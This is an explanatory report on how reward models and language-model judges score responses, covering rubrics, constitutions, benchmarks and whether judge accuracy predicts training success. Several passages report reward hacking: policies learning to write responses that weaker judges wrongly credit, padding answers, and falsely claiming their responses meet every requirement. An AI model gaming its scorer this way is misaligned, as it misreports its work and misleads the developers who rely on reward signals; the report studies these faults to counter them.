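The same formula can describe the difference between any two language models as a reward. Christian and colleagues used a version of it to calculate the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. They adjusted the formula to ignore words that neither model would produce. They compared 21 pairs of models from the two families on the question about the greatest thing ever, and "Freedom" had a higher implicit reward than "Love" in every pair.

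## Can a language model judge responses from written instructions?

An ordinary reward model learns an unwritten standard from thousands of past choices. A company that wants short answers from its customer-service chatbot and detailed ones from its research assistant therefore has to collect new comparisons for each product and train two reward models. A cheaper option is to describe each standard in ordinary words and have a language model that follows instructions apply it.

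Many recent training recipes use a language model to judge responses from written instructions, and its verdicts are good enough to train on. But the verdicts can change with things that should not matter, such as which response comes first, and written criteria miss much of what makes a response good.

### Prompting a model to judge

The simplest design is a prompted model judge. The developer gives a general-purpose language model the user's prompt, one or more responses, and instructions to return a score or pick a winner. A program then extracts the number or letter from the judge's text and passes it to the training process. The developer doesn't have to train the judge or collect comparisons.

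If the judge picks the better of two responses, the program has to turn those choices into scores. It can have the judge compare every response with every other and count the wins, or compare each response with one fixed answer to the same prompt. For 16 responses, the first method takes 120 comparisons and the second takes 16. The fixed answer has to be roughly as good as the policy's own responses, because a policy that always beats it gets the same reward for everything it writes.

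Prompted judges are less easily misled by appearance than many reward models. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. The correct response looks more polished in the easy pairs, but in the hard pairs it is plain and concise while the wrong one is detailed and well formatted.

| Scorer | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
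|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | 89.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| RewardAnything (Qwen3-8B trained to judge) | 89.4% | 84.4% |

When the worse response has the more appealing style, the reward model does little better than guessing. The judges were instructed to put factual accuracy ahead of length and presentation, but an ordinary reward model is not trained to follow such an instruction. However, a strong model is not necessarily a strong judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 57.9% across the whole test, well below the much smaller Qwen model.

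### Principles in place of labels

Training with written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train a model to avoid harmful responses without asking people to label thousands of them, so they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

Training had two phases. In the first, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second phase, a language model read two responses along with a principle and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train an ordinary reward model, which scored the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

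This method is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The standard for harmlessness comes from a document that anyone can read and edit, but the reward model still learns from examples of how a language model applied that standard.

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe a constitution as criteria that developers fix before seeing any particular prompt. It therefore takes little effort to write and is broad in scope. But with a principle such as "choose the less harmful response", the judge must work out what would be harmful in each case.

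### Training the judge

Developers can also train a language model specifically to judge, which makes it a generative reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one. The judge reads a conversation and two possible responses, writes about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two. During training, it writes eight such evaluations for each comparison, and the more accurate ones become more probable. This is the training step described earlier, with the judge as the policy.

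Yu, Zeng and colleagues trained a judge to follow any principle it is given. They wrote 200 principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four leading language models ranked responses under each principle, and the rankings they agreed on became the labels. For the test, the researchers kept only the rankings that two human annotators both accepted.

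Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on the unfamiliar principles from 71.3% to 81.9%. The Skywork reward model, which learned one fixed standard from preference data, reached 63.0%. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5% without special training, but its score is probably too high because it was one of the four models that supplied the labels. When Qwen3-8B was trained only to imitate the same labelled evaluations, without reinforcement learning, its accuracy fell to 62.3%, below the untrained model's 71.3%.

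Written reasoning also helped. When the researchers had the trained judge give its scores without reasoning first, its accuracy dropped from 81.9% to 73.9%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the judge had not been trained to score this way, so a judge trained to answer directly might lose less accuracy.

In principle, the reasoning also lets a developer see why a response won. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that training usually checks only the final verdict. A judge can pick the right response because it is longer, then write reasons unrelated to the choice.

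Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Their judge writes its own criteria, decides which response wins on each one, and then picks an overall winner. The researchers compared the judge's evaluations with reference evaluations that a language model had produced from detailed human feedback.

| Training | Correct overall winner | Correct on individual criteria |
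|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Then rewarded for the overall winner | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| Then rewarded for the individual criteria as well | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Rewarding the judge only for its final verdict made it slightly better at picking the winning response but worse at explaining its choice. To correct this, the researchers trained a second model that sees only the two responses and a single criterion, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with it. The second model can also be wrong, but it can't copy the judge's overall verdict because it doesn't see it. The researchers also trained the judge to organise its evaluations as high-quality reference rubrics do.

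Once trained, a judge that follows written instructions can replace a dataset of comparisons. Yu, Zeng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with one written principle and 2,000 prompts, and collected no human preferences for this run. The principle was to favour responses that refuse dangerous requests gently, offer alternatives, and answer safe requests that only sound dangerous. After training, the policy refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its refusals of unsafe requests included a constructive alternative.

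### Rubrics

A rubric does part of the judge's work in advance, by spelling out what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores on its criteria:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ × sₖ

Here sₖ is the score on criterion k, wₖ is the weight of that criterion, and Σ means the sum over all criteria. If the weights add up to one and each score lies between 0 and 1, the reward also lies between 0 and 1.

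Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin and I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. The table gives scores for three answers. The unsafe answer is written in warm, clear prose. It recommends taking ibuprofen with food and lists the warning signs that mean someone should go to hospital. The blunt answer reads, "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding."

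| Criterion | Weight | Fluent but unsafe | Safe but blunt | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when a headache needs urgent care | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains clearly what to do about the pain | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.5** | **1.0** |

The unsafe answer fails the most important criterion but makes up for it on the other two, so it gets the same score as the safe but blunt answer. If the policy writes these two answers and an irrelevant one that scores 0, the average score is 0.33. The unsafe answer then has an advantage of 0.17, so training makes it more likely.

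A heavier weight on safety would reduce the problem without removing it, since any positive score can be above average in a bad enough group. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead marks some criteria as essential. A response that fails an essential criterion gets zero, however well it does on the rest. In the example, the unsafe answer would get 0 and the blunt answer would keep its 0.5. But if every response to a prompt fails an essential criterion, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

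Methods differ in the scale the judge uses to score each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses yes or no, and its formula also allows criteria that describe faults, where a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. Yu, Wang and colleagues let the judge give half credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models to write research reports, uses whole numbers from 0 to 4. Yes-or-no scores are the easiest to combine, but they treat a nearly complete answer the same as a missing one.

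### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write the criteria. Doctors wrote a rubric for each of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a widely used test of medical responses. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on some of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. During training, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run, less than the $16 cost of a single lawyer's judgement in the study by Yang and colleagues.

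Few developers can afford to have experts write rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts, so language models write most training rubrics. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, found that a model working from one general point of view tends to miss things. In their example, the prompt was a request to analyse the strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The model's rubric gave high weights to listing all the companies and describing each one, which no single response could do properly. A thin set of notes on famous companies could pass.

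Fu and colleagues then asked the model to write criteria from the viewpoints of five roles: a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist. The new rubric gave the most weight to criteria such as admitting that the task was impractical and avoiding claims that nobody could check. They trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 questions with each type of rubric. The five-role version beat the best single-role version by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, and by 3.4 points on the hardest part of HealthBench.

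A model can also infer criteria from preferences. *RankBuffer* (2026) shows a model seven responses to a prompt, ordered from best to worst, and has it write three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare a winning response with a losing one, quote the passages that support each difference it finds, and turn the differences into criteria. The researchers keep these criteria only if a judge using them picks the response that the dataset marks as the winner.

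This filtering can make a rubric shorter without making it less useful. In an existing collection, most comparisons came with at least seven criteria, and removing one or two from each changed a reward model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics using only 3,000 examples. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model then used those rubrics to judge the hard pairs in RM-Bench and got 81.1% right, compared with 44.8% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

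### Two training experiments

Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei tested rubrics on questions about images. A program can check the final answer to many of these questions, but a reward based only on that answer treats misreading a chart and faulty arithmetic alike. Each rubric therefore includes criteria for intermediate steps. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model finds that value in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge scores the criteria that need interpretation.

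The researchers trained the same Qwen model on three datasets, once with a reward for the final answer and once with rubrics. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 visual tests.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Training with rubrics scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than the other method on all three datasets. The researchers used the same 15 tests to choose the best saved version of each model and to report its score, which raises the scores for both methods. Many of the test questions have definite answers, so the experiment supports using rubrics to give credit for steps towards a checkable answer, but is weaker evidence for using them to judge advice or essays.

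Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on open-ended medical and scientific questions, where grading depends more on rubrics. They compared two judges, checking each against the majority verdict of three stronger models from different companies. On the Qwen model's responses before training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run, did so in 4.8% and 5.5%.

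During training, the weaker judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger one, although its error rate at the start was only two to four times as high. The policy had probably learned to write the kinds of response the weaker judge gets wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, however, argues that this type of training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two findings are compatible if scattered errors do little harm and repeatable ones do a lot, which is what Gupta and Joshi concluded about program-checked rewards.

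The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. On the warfarin question, for example, a judge might give credit when an answer meets only half of a criterion, such as one that warns about bleeding but still recommends ibuprofen. It might read something into the answer, such as treating "check with your pharmacist" as a warning about bleeding. Or it might accept a related point in place of the required one, such as a remark that ibuprofen can upset the stomach. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

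The most serious problem was that, even with accurate judging, training on rubrics could produce responses that the models judged worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare medical responses from the original model with responses from the model trained using the better judge. The three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

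The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could be padded or misleading. The researchers did not rewrite the rubrics to test this explanation, and no people took part in the final comparison. But the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the rubrics must account for most of the difference.

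### How developers combine the methods

Developers of openly released models publish the most detail about their rewards, and their recent reports describe combining several kinds. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training a Chinese model with fixed rules, ordinary reward models and generative reward models. According to the report, ordinary reward models are efficient and give steadier scores than generative ones, but they are easier to exploit.

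*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses different scoring methods for different tasks. Each prompt with a checkable answer has its own checker. For other prompts, a generative reward model compares the response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response would beat it. A rubric judge scores research reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

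NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the largest mixture of checkers and reward models. During the main stage of reinforcement learning, a program sends each response to the checker or reward model for its type of task. Programming solutions must pass every test to earn a reward. When NVIDIA trains a specialised reasoning model, it uses another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to check the mathematics and science answers. This is a sensible use of a judge because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers in science.

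NVIDIA trains a separate model for conversation. A generative reward model compares each of the conversation model's responses with one from Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and the reward is the average score over several criteria. The final Super model then learns from the conversation model and the other specialised models by raising the probability of tokens to which they assign a higher probability than it does.

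Some mixtures add all the parts into one number. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives 50% of the weight to the rubric, 20% to format, 20% to citations and 10% to the use of search. A report could earn half the maximum reward without meeting any criterion about its content. As with the warfarin answer, the weights determine which failures a response can offset elsewhere.

### Known faults and their remedies

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

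score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the more dangerous part, because it depends on features of the response that the policy can learn to produce.

When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, the three judges switched to the other response on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the 2,500 pairs. A judge that chose at random would switch about half the time, so the worst judge was not far from guessing. The usual remedy is to run both orders and either average the results or keep only the verdicts that agree. This doubles the number of judgements, and keeping only consistent verdicts left Jha with 1,383 usable pairs from the worst judge. Even a consistent verdict may be wrong, since a judge can prefer the worse response in both orders.

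**Output format.** Jha also asked one judge for the same verdict in two formats, once inside a short structured record and once as a single token. With the question's wording and all other settings unchanged, the verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Where the winner changed, 146 verdicts moved from the first response to the second and 3 moved the other way. Keeping one format throughout a training run makes the scores comparable, but someone still has to check which format gives better verdicts.

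Judges often favour long responses, and developers usually correct for this outside the judge's instructions. *Step 3.5 Flash* lowers the estimated probability of winning for overlong responses, which its developers say effectively limits the growth in length. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts the reward for length and gives a bonus for conciseness only to responses of good enough quality. Without that condition, the policy could earn the bonus with short, useless answers. Results on RM-Bench's hard pairs suggest that instructions help too. But a rubric that rewards responses only for what they include will encourage long responses even if the judge has no preference for length.

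A judge may also prefer writing that resembles its own, especially when the judge and the policy come from the same family of models. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from several families for their final comparisons, which reduces the influence of any one model's preferences but not of preferences that all the judges share. Some policies have also learned to claim that their own responses meet every requirement, and judges can wrongly count these claims as evidence.

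**Missing answers.** Yu, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,000 defective responses, 250 of each type, and measured how often their trained judge gave undeserved credit. The table compares their full method with two weaker versions. In one, the judge decides every criterion itself, with no program to check values. In the other, the judge is given the correct values while it looks for them in the response.

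| Type of response | Full method | No program check | Correct values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without a final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary responses, all three versions were about 95% accurate, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Hiding the correct values helps because the judge cannot copy them from its instructions and credit them to the response. The full method still credits more than one in ten responses that never state an answer.

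Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy cannot concentrate on a fixed list. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and a stronger judge then gave higher scores to the model's responses on new tasks. In the warfarin example, however, removing the criterion about bleeding would give the unsafe answer full marks for that step, so it would be better to exempt safety criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training and can be combined with methods that work during training.

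### Where people still decide

People choose the standard in all these designs, directly or indirectly. They write a constitution directly. For rubrics, they may write the criteria, as the doctors did for HealthBench, or supply preferences from which a model derives them. Generative reward models mostly learn from comparisons, many of them made by people. The judges in NVIDIA's reports, for example, are trained with a method built around the human judgements in HelpSteer3. A judge's judgements can also be closer to one group's than to another's, as Jha found.

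People also check the results, or the models that judge them. Two annotators reviewed every ranking in the test that Yu, Zeng and colleagues built, and agreed on 89% of the decisions to accept or reject. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three strongest judge models with medical and scientific experts. On a measure that gives equal weight to criteria met and not met, the models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, about as high as experts score when compared with each other.

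People were much less directly involved in the Huawei experiment. Leading language models wrote the rubrics and labelled the judge's training examples. The policy's scores came from that judge and from programs, and the final tests used fixed rules and another language model. Human judgement entered mainly through the answers that came with the datasets and the human preferences on which developers had trained the leading models.

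## How is a stand-in tested, and does a good test result predict good training?

Developers usually test a reward model or model judge on responses whose order of quality they already know, and count how often it ranks them correctly. This takes much less work than training a policy against the scorer and then judging the policy. But the test is only useful if scorers that do well on it also produce good policies when used in training.

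### Ranking accuracy

A reward model's ranking accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. For example, a model that does this for four of five pairs has a ranking accuracy of 80%.

| Pair | Score of preferred response | Score of other response | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | No |
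| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.7 | −1.0 | Yes |

Four of the five pairs are in the right order, so the ranking accuracy is 80%. Pair 2 counts as much as pair 1, although its gap is 0.1 and pair 1's is 1.7. Dividing every score by 1,000 would leave the accuracy at 80%. Training, however, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

Some tests give the scorer one good response and several bad ones, and it succeeds only if it scores the good one highest. With three bad responses, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A scorer with a 90% chance of scoring the good response above each bad one would succeed 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. A score of 73% on this kind of test can therefore be as good as 90% on a test that uses pairs.

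### RewardBench 2

The best-known test of the one-in-four kind is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests that people had typed to a chatbot, so a scorer is unlikely to have seen them in training. The table gives the source of the labels in each domain and the scores of the best reward model in the study (Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters) and of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted judge.

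| Domain | Prompts | What decides which response is right | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models, which must agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program, then a manual check | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | A model judge with a rubric, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
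| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| **Average** | | | **84.1** | **79.5** |

The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would teach a policy to say "red" every time.

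Malik and colleagues chose questions where one response is plainly right, and used no votes from ordinary people on which response they liked better, because such votes are subjective. People wrote most of the prompts and the researchers checked many of the labels by hand, but the labels in the largest domains depend on language models or on how the wrong responses were made. The scores date from 2025, and newer judges may do better.

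### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test that measures human preference and correctness separately. The human preference part uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where 6,120 people compared responses from 20 leading models.

The correctness part uses questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Four language models answered each sampled question 32 times, and a program marked every answer. The researchers dropped most questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. The final set has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model. This resembles training, where a scorer has to tell apart several attempts by the same policy.

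| Scorer | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B (reward model) | 64.6% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (prompted judge) | 67.3% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini (prompted judge) | 66.5% | 63% |

No scorer could come close to 100% on the human votes, because two people comparing the same responses often disagree. That limit doesn't apply to the correctness labels. Athene-RM-70B chose the right answer in 79% of the mathematics pairs but only 59% of the pairs from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A simple rule based on length got 31% of the programming pairs right, far worse than guessing, so length was a misleading guide to whether a program worked.

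### Preferences of particular users

Newer reward models still do poorly when the right choice depends on who is asking. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions, each with two responses written by a language model. One response addressed what that user wanted to know, and the other deliberately avoided it. Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. Responses that addressed the user's wishes averaged more than 4.8 for doing so, and those that avoided them averaged less than 1.5, while both kinds scored above 4.2 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

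The best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly between 72% and 76% of the time, depending on the subject. But in the main test the scorers were given only the question and the responses, with no information about the user, so most of what the user wanted was unavailable to them. Ma and colleagues think the scorers beat chance because personal wishes partly overlap with what most people like. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which gave the scorers another basis for choosing. The result is stronger evidence that a single score cannot suit every user than that the scorers judge badly.

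### Choosing a response and training a policy

Reward models are commonly used to select responses and to train policies, and ranking accuracy predicts success in selection much better than success in training. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N responses and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

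They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies. But every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and that suited the policy, raised that average to about 60, regardless of where in the range it scored.

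The exceptions were reward models that started from Meta's finished Llama model instead of Tülu, or that had learned only from prompts unlike those used to train the policy. They had high benchmark scores but trained much weaker policies, and several of the highest-scoring ones hardly improved the policy at all. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own policy as the starting point, instead of downloading the reward model itself. The experiments do not show why the starting point matters so much.

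Frick and colleagues found a closer link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it. They had nine reward models each choose good and bad responses from the same 128,000 samples, then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's choices. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

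The best model was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama. At that gap, people would prefer the best model to the untrained one about 55% of the time. Four of the nine trained models were rated slightly below the untrained one, but the differences were within the margin of error. Accuracy on human votes was the best single predictor of the final ratings, and the benchmark as a whole had a correlation of 0.77 with them. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings among these leading reward models.

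The correlation comes from only nine reward models, so by a standard formula the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers looked at many measures before naming the best one, which tends to exaggerate that measure's correlation. The design also made prediction easier than usual. The reward models scored only responses from the untrained Llama, not from a policy that was changing, and the test votes came from the same website as the votes on the trained models.

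### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested the link between test results and training results in a setting where the policy changes. They trained policies to write short stories, with model judges of five sizes choosing the better of two stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered directly.

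The study replaced people with a gold evaluator, a scorer that an experiment treats as the truth. This was a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The gold evaluator labelled the comparisons used to train the smaller judges, and it rated the stories written by the finished policies, which no person judged.

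The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but training with them usually produced worse policies than training with judges that answered directly. The researchers saved stories from each policy at regular intervals during training and had the gold evaluator compare them, which gave each saved version of the policy an Elo rating. For each of eight combinations of judge size and policy size, they compared the best version produced with each kind of judge. Training with the direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight. Its lead averaged 126 Elo points over all eight, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. In five combinations, the lead was too large to be explained by chance in which comparisons the gold evaluator made.

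The same thing happened with successive versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

This does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation, so either difference could explain the result. The gold evaluator also answered directly and came from the same Qwen family as the judges, so it may have favoured the same kinds of story as the judges that answered directly. The researchers checked this in two of the eight combinations by having another, much larger Qwen model compare 40 pairs of stories from each.

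| Judge size (policy of 4 billion parameters) | Direct judge's wins implied by gold ratings | Wins according to the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| 14 billion | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

With the second model as evaluator, the advantage was smaller in both cases, and in one the policy trained by the reasoning judge did better. Samples of 40 are small and the ratings are uncertain, but some of the reported advantage was probably specific to the gold evaluator. It is safer to conclude that higher accuracy did not lead to better training, even when the same model measured both.

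### Errors that help and errors that harm

Ranking accuracy weights every mistake equally, but Shang and colleagues show mathematically that some mistakes matter more than others in reinforcement learning. The push that training gives a response is its probability multiplied by its advantage, so a mistake's effect depends on how likely the policy is to write the response and on whether the mistaken score is above or below the policy's average.

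A reward model's mistake about a response is harmless if the policy almost never writes that response. It is usually harmless, too, if a poor response gets the wrong score but still scores below average, because training makes the response less likely either way. A mistake is harmful if a bad response scores higher than the best one, because training then favors the bad response. It can also be harmful if a bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score.

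More surprisingly, a reward model's mistake can help training. Suppose a request for advice has only three possible responses: an excellent one that deserves a score of 1, a generic one that deserves 0.8, and a useless one that deserves −1. At first the policy writes them 5%, 45% and 50% of the time, respectively.

With correct scores, the average reward is −0.09. The excellent response has the largest advantage, 1.09, but the policy rarely produces it, so its push is only 0.05. The generic response has an advantage of 0.89 and a push of 0.40. The table shows how the probabilities change as training continues, using the same simplified policy as the worked example at the start of the report. In the last two columns, the scorer wrongly gives the generic response −1.

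| Steps | Excellent (correct scores) | Generic (correct scores) | Excellent (generic scored −1) | Generic (generic scored −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% | 12% | 42% |
| 10 | 2% | 94% | 67% | 17% |
| 120 | 1% | 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

With correct scores, the policy soon writes the generic response almost every time, so the average reward is close to 0.8. The excellent response then has an advantage of only 0.2, and the policy writes it about once in 85 attempts, so it contributes very little to each update. Its probability eventually recovers, but takes about 500 steps to reach one half, compared with ten steps under the mistaken score.

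The mistaken scorer has lower ranking accuracy because it gives the generic and useless responses the same score, so it orders only two of the three pairs correctly, while the correct scorer orders all three. Shang and colleagues prove that making the best response rarer at the start can lengthen the delay without limit.

The effect may be weaker in a real network, because raising the probability of a good response also raises the probability of similar, better ones. But it also appeared when a small Qwen model was trained on prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for meeting both could teach it both. This works only if the model sometimes meets both by chance. Otherwise every response scores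 zero, so half credit is the better way to begin.

### When all the scores are nearly equal

A scorer can also rank responses well on a fixed test and then give almost the same score to everything the policy writes. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, while looking for judges that need less compute. Most of their judges were probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden state, much like the final layer of a reward model, and estimates the probability that a response meets one rubric criterion. They built probes on Qwen models of four sizes and compared them with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote out its verdicts.

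In one study, researchers first measured how well each judge matched GPT-4o's verdicts on fixed answers to science questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They then trained the same policy with each judge and had GPT-4o score the results. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed responses | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
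| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The largest probe agreed most closely with GPT-4o on the fixed responses but produced the weakest policy when used for training. The judge that wrote out its verdicts was by far the least accurate on those responses, but it produced a better policy than the largest probe did.

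To find out why, Xie and colleagues looked at the scores the judges gave late in training to groups of four responses that the policy wrote to the same prompt. The largest probe gave all four responses more than 0.95 in every group they examined, and the scores within a group typically differed by only 0.0005. The typical difference was 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts.

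Nearly equal scores leave the policy little to learn from. GRPO, the algorithm in this study, normally divides advantages by the spread of scores within each group of responses, which restores the size of the updates but adds no information. If four responses score 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000, the division makes the last one look far better than the first, even though the difference may be only noise.

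The explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers examined only eight groups of responses per judge, all from the end of training. By then the policy may already have learned to write responses that the largest probe scored highly, so the equal scores may be partly a result of bad training rather than its cause. The researchers also trained only one policy with each judge, and GPT-4o scored it on only 100 prompts. The difference between the 1.7-billion and 8-billion probes is large enough to take seriously, but the judges ranked between them could easily change order in a second run. The 1.7-billion probe used in training was also trained on fewer labels than the one in the fixed test, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same probe.

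### What a useful test includes

A public benchmark is good for rejecting poor scorers, but to choose among the rest, a developer needs to test them on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. Scorers can also be much less accurate on unfamiliar writing. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other language models to their fixed test, the agreement of the 1.7-billion-parameter probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741. The policy's writing changes during training, so the developer also needs to repeat the test later.

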